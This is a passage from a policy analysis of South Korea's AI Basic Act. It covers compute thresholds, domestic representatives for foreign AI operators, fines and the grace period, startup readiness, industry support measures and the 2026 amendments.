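Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Park argues that the threshold needs rethinking because it leaves out the computing models do while they answer, which now gives them much of their ability. A small model can also be dangerous if it specialises in something harmful. ITIF would rather the government define the outcomes it wants and test whether systems achieve them than rely on "box-ticking paperwork".

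A training compute threshold makes sense as a first filter because a developer can estimate compute before a model is finished. Tests would measure risk more directly, but someone has to decide which models to test. The decree's weakness is that its other two conditions can only remove models from the class, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations stays out however dangerous it proves to be.

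The amendment bills of summer 2026 include proposals on dangerous models and on AI that manages workers. A rule based on danger could cover models below the computing threshold, depending on how lawmakers define "dangerous". The Act doesn't specifically mention managing workers. Using software to assign shifts or rate performance might count as an evaluation that significantly affects a person's rights, but the Act's employment example is hiring, and the guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated.

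## Foreign companies, suspended fines and support for industry

Much of the AI that South Koreans use comes from foreign companies. Article 4 of the Act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users, so a chatbot run from California has the same labelling duties as one run from Seoul. Those duties are harder to enforce against foreign companies because the ministry may have no local office to visit or person to contact. Article 36 therefore requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company in South Korea that acts for them.

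### Who must appoint a representative

The requirement applies to operators without an address or place of business in South Korea. Article 29 of the decree sets four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough, as 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a lawyer's column on the subject, explains:

- The company's total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won.
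- An average of at least 1 million people in South Korea used its AI each day over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

A company with total revenue of 800 billion won, AI revenue of 12 billion won and 300,000 daily users in South Korea must appoint a representative because its AI revenue is above 10 billion won, even though its total revenue and user count are below their thresholds. Exchange rates can also determine whether a company must appoint one, because foreign revenue is converted at the previous year's average rate. AI revenue of $7 million is below the threshold at 1,400 won to the dollar (9.8 billion won) but above it at 1,450 (10.15 billion won).

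A commentary on the legal site Mondaq traces the tests for total revenue and users to South Korea's privacy law. The test for AI revenue is new and by far the easiest to meet. The US International Trade Administration converts the thresholds to $662 million in total revenue and $6.6 million in AI revenue. Many AI startups earn more than $6.6 million, and the decree does not appear to limit the test to revenue earned in South Korea.

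The condition about past fines, which replaced the draft's condition about data requests, will probably matter least. To apply it, the ministry would first have to issue an order and impose a fine without a representative to deal with, and no company can newly meet the condition while fines are suspended.

### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of safety measures for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the company's measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the breach counts as the company's own under Article 36.

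The representative does not have to be a Korean citizen, though the ministry's help desk expects someone who can communicate well in Korean. The company must send the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address to the ministry and publish them on its website.

None of the representative's tasks concerns notice or labelling, the duties that most foreign services have. A user who finds an unlabelled deepfake can look up the representative's email address, but the representative has no evident duty to act on the complaint. If the government is still right that no model counts as high-performance AI, there are no safety results to submit either. For now, the appointment mainly gives the ministry someone to contact.

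### Which companies have appointed one

In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named two companies likely to need a representative in South Korea. By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the duty took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported the appointment to the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had applied and was correcting its filing, while OpenAI had not finished the process.

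Google and OpenAI both have subsidiaries in South Korea, so it isn't obvious that Article 36 applies to them. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that it depends on who actually runs the service. If the head office abroad runs it, the head office needs a representative, even if it has a subsidiary in Seoul.

People in the industry gave two reasons for the delay. The large companies had been discussing the Act with the government since before it took effect, so a formal contact did not seem urgent. Some were waiting to see whether the rules would change. A bill from May 2026 would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint it first, and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that works for the ministry, has commissioned a study of the criteria and tasks. The ministry planned to meet the companies before the end of 2026 to press them to file, but it had little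 other leverage while the fine was suspended.

Other regulators have gone further with similar rules. Before a stricter privacy law took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator checked foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries. It advised 16 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to appoint the subsidiary as their representative rather than a law firm or other outside company. The Fair Trade Commission also requires representatives under e-commerce law. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that qualifying platforms must appoint one by 21 January 2027 and may face immediate investigation if they don't.

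### What a breach costs

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, which the American law firm Cooley (2026) puts at about $21,000. The ministry can impose a fine directly for some breaches, but must first issue a corrective order for others.

| Breach | First step | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice to users | Fine | Up to 30 million won |
| No domestic representative | Fine | 20 million won |
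| Missing label or deepfake disclosure | Corrective order | Up to 30 million won if the company disobeys |
| Neglect of the duties for high-impact AI | Corrective order | Up to 30 million won if the company disobeys |

The decree's second annex sets the fine for not having a representative at 20 million won for the first breach and every later one. 이 points out that fines of this kind usually rise with repetition, so a company doesn't get a lower fine for its first breach here. But for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the fine is 0.002 percent of a year's sales, and hiring a law firm as representative could easily cost more.

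Because of the order of the steps, a company that leaves one sentence out of its terms of service risks an immediate fine, while a company whose video tool produces unlabelled deepfakes first gets a chance to fix the problem. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign investors, describes the same leniency for high-impact AI. Leniency makes sense there because companies may honestly disagree with the ministry about whether a system is high-impact, but it is harder to defend for unlabelled deepfakes.

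Cooley adds that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A few days offline would cost a large company far more than 30 million won. But the penalty for ignoring a suspension order appears to be the same small fine, so the power is less effective against companies unwilling to comply.

### The grace period

The ministry is not imposing these fines for now. In December 2025 it refused to suspend the duties themselves, but it then announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim, the period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The duties still apply, so a company that omits a required label is breaking the law, but the ministry will normally do no more than advise it.

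The ministry will make exceptions and investigate if an AI system is involved in deaths, human rights violations or something else that causes serious public concern. For example, it could investigate hiring software that rejected every woman who applied, but not a missing logo on a cartoon. Shin & Kim describes these exceptions as applying to investigations, so it is unclear whether the ministry could also fine the company afterwards.

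The ministry set a minimum length for the grace period but no end date, so fines could begin as early as 22 January 2027. Seoul Shinmun, a daily newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the ministry was revising its guideline on high-impact AI and aimed to finish in January 2027, or in the first half of the year at the latest. If fines start before the new guideline is out, companies will have to comply with criteria that the ministry has already decided to replace. It would be more sensible to tie the end of the grace period to the guideline's publication.

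### The help desk and the startups

The ministry runs a help desk to advise companies during the grace period. On 31 March 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that weekly consultations had dropped to a third of their earlier level. The Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that the desk had received 461 online requests by late September, of which 212, or 46 percent, concerned transparency.

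A fall in questions could mean that companies had found their answers, or that they had stopped asking because nobody would fine them. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since the newspaper found companies still confused about labelling and high-impact AI eight months after the Act took effect.

In a survey by the Startup Alliance, 98 percent of 101 startups felt unready for the Act. The sample is small, and firms that feel unready may still be able to comply, but the figure is too high to blame on a few careless firms. Startups have to read the same guidelines as Naver or Google, usually without a legal department, so it is harder for them to work out what the law requires. They therefore have a fair case for more time and a stronger case for clearer rules.

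Large companies want relief too. On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, proposed 19 changes to the Act, Busan Ilbo reported. One complaint was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. This looks overstated for ordinary office use. The notice and labelling duties already have an exception for internal business, and *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), another lawyer's column, explains that a company does not become a deployer merely because its staff summarise documents with generative AI. The complaint is stronger for in-house systems that might count as high-impact, where the law is much less clear.

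### Whether the Act has any bite

Critics attacked the November 2025 draft from both sides. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, summed up the debate as one between "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness".

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, had already made the first case in September, in an IAPP commentary in which he called the Act "all roar, no bite". Min argued that the ministry had weakened enforcement with a grace period that it likened to a regulatory moratorium in its own documents, and a maximum fine too small to deter anyone. In Min's view, it had also narrowed the law's reach by adding no high-impact areas to the decree, setting a high computing threshold, and requiring representatives only from the largest technology companies. Min concluded that meaningful oversight would have to come from privacy law, which an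 experienced regulator enforces.

Most of Min's account has proved accurate. The final decree kept the choices that Min criticised, and the privacy regulator was already correcting companies' choice of representative while the ministry was still asking companies to appoint one. But Min's claim about the largest companies is wrong, because the threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue can apply to fairly small ones. Min also expected a grace period of several years, but the ministry has so far promised only one year.

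The ministry argued for the minimum necessary regulation and a period of guidance before fines, Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025. The startup survey supports this approach. If nearly all startups felt unready, fines in January 2026 would mostly have punished firms that were confused about the rules, and some firms might have dropped useful products to avoid the risk.

That argument does not apply to the duty to appoint a domestic representative. Google and OpenAI have lawyers, and they need only choose someone and send the ministry a letter. The ministry could have suspended fines for the duties that are hard to interpret and enforced this one from the first day. Instead, it suspended fines for both, which gave the largest foreign companies a reprieve designed for firms that were struggling to understand the law.

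### Research, data and clusters

The Act's provisions for promoting the AI industry apply regardless of the grace period. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree listed the projects the government could support, including research and development and building training datasets. The Act also provides for help with adopting AI, such as consulting, staff training and funds for small firms, and for geographic clusters of AI companies and research bodies. When the ministry announced the suspension of fines, it promised consulting and financial support to help with the costs of compliance.

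An amendment to the Act passed in October 2026 requires projects to share through AI Hub, the state's data platform, any training data they build with government money, according to Newspim, a Korean news agency. It also provides for a single service for locating public and private datasets. These measures could help small developers more than a grant would, since they can rarely afford to collect large datasets themselves.

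### The July 2026 amendment

The National Assembly revised the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. The changes to the National AI Strategy Committee and to support for specialists applied from 22 January 2026. The other changes needed an amended decree. The ministry published a draft for comment on 21 May, and the amended decree took effect on 21 July.

The amendment's most important part concerns public procurement. Under the revised Act, public bodies are to give AI products and services priority when they buy. Under the amended decree, according to Shin & Kim's account of the May draft, products qualify if the Korean AI industry association confirms that they use AI or the ministry lists them by notice. A separate technology association helps with the technical review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Officials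 who buy such products are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

The protection for officials removes a real obstacle, because officials who expect blame for a failed purchase tend to buy what their office bought last time. But the association checks only that a product contains AI, not that it works well or outperforms simpler software. This check is also separate from the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, so a system for deciding welfare claims could qualify for priority before anyone has examined its effect on claimants.

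The amendment also defines the groups that have difficulty using AI. They include people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over and welfare recipients, along with the job seekers, farmers and others whom the May draft added. The ministry chose a wide definition out of concern that people without access to expensive, powerful AI services might fall behind. The revised Act requires the government to let these groups take part in making policy. National and local government may also pay some or all of the cost of AI products for these groups, for science and engineering personnel, and for talented people at universities outside the capital region. Since the payments are optional, their value will depend on budgets.

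Two further provisions deal with investment and research:

- Heads of government agencies can ask Korea Venture Investment, which manages a state fund that invests in venture funds, to draw up a plan for investing in AI.
- Universities, companies and other bodies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission, if they meet requirements on facilities, staff and finances. The state can then support them with research money, infrastructure and administrative help.

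### Revising the Act again

At the end of March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry formed a 50-person study group to prepare a wider revision. The group has separate panels for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. Each panel discusses the issues, and the full group then tries to reconcile their views. ZDNet Korea reported that since September a smaller group of the panels' leading members and outside experts has been turning the results into draft articles. It is also considering the Assembly members' bills and newer subjects such as AI agents and robots. The ministry planned to pursue the revision in the fourth quarter of 2026.

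NIA, which runs the drafting, has said it may write two versions of an article where the panels sharply disagree. That would be more honest than a vague compromise, but it would leave the hardest choices to the ministry and the Assembly.

The legislative framework that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted on 6 November 2026 limits those choices. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in AI bills. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Besides the preference for amending existing laws, 김 reports two principles that affect companies directly. Rules for business should clarify existing standards more than add new duties. But the government should legislate quickly if misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot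 deal with. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, told the meeting that the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to the Electronic Times.

These aims conflict over the people whom AI systems affect. The committee wants the high-impact duties to protect the "affected person" instead of the "user". This change would require a supplier of hiring software to protect thousands of applicants it never meets, which would add to its existing duties rather than just clarify them.
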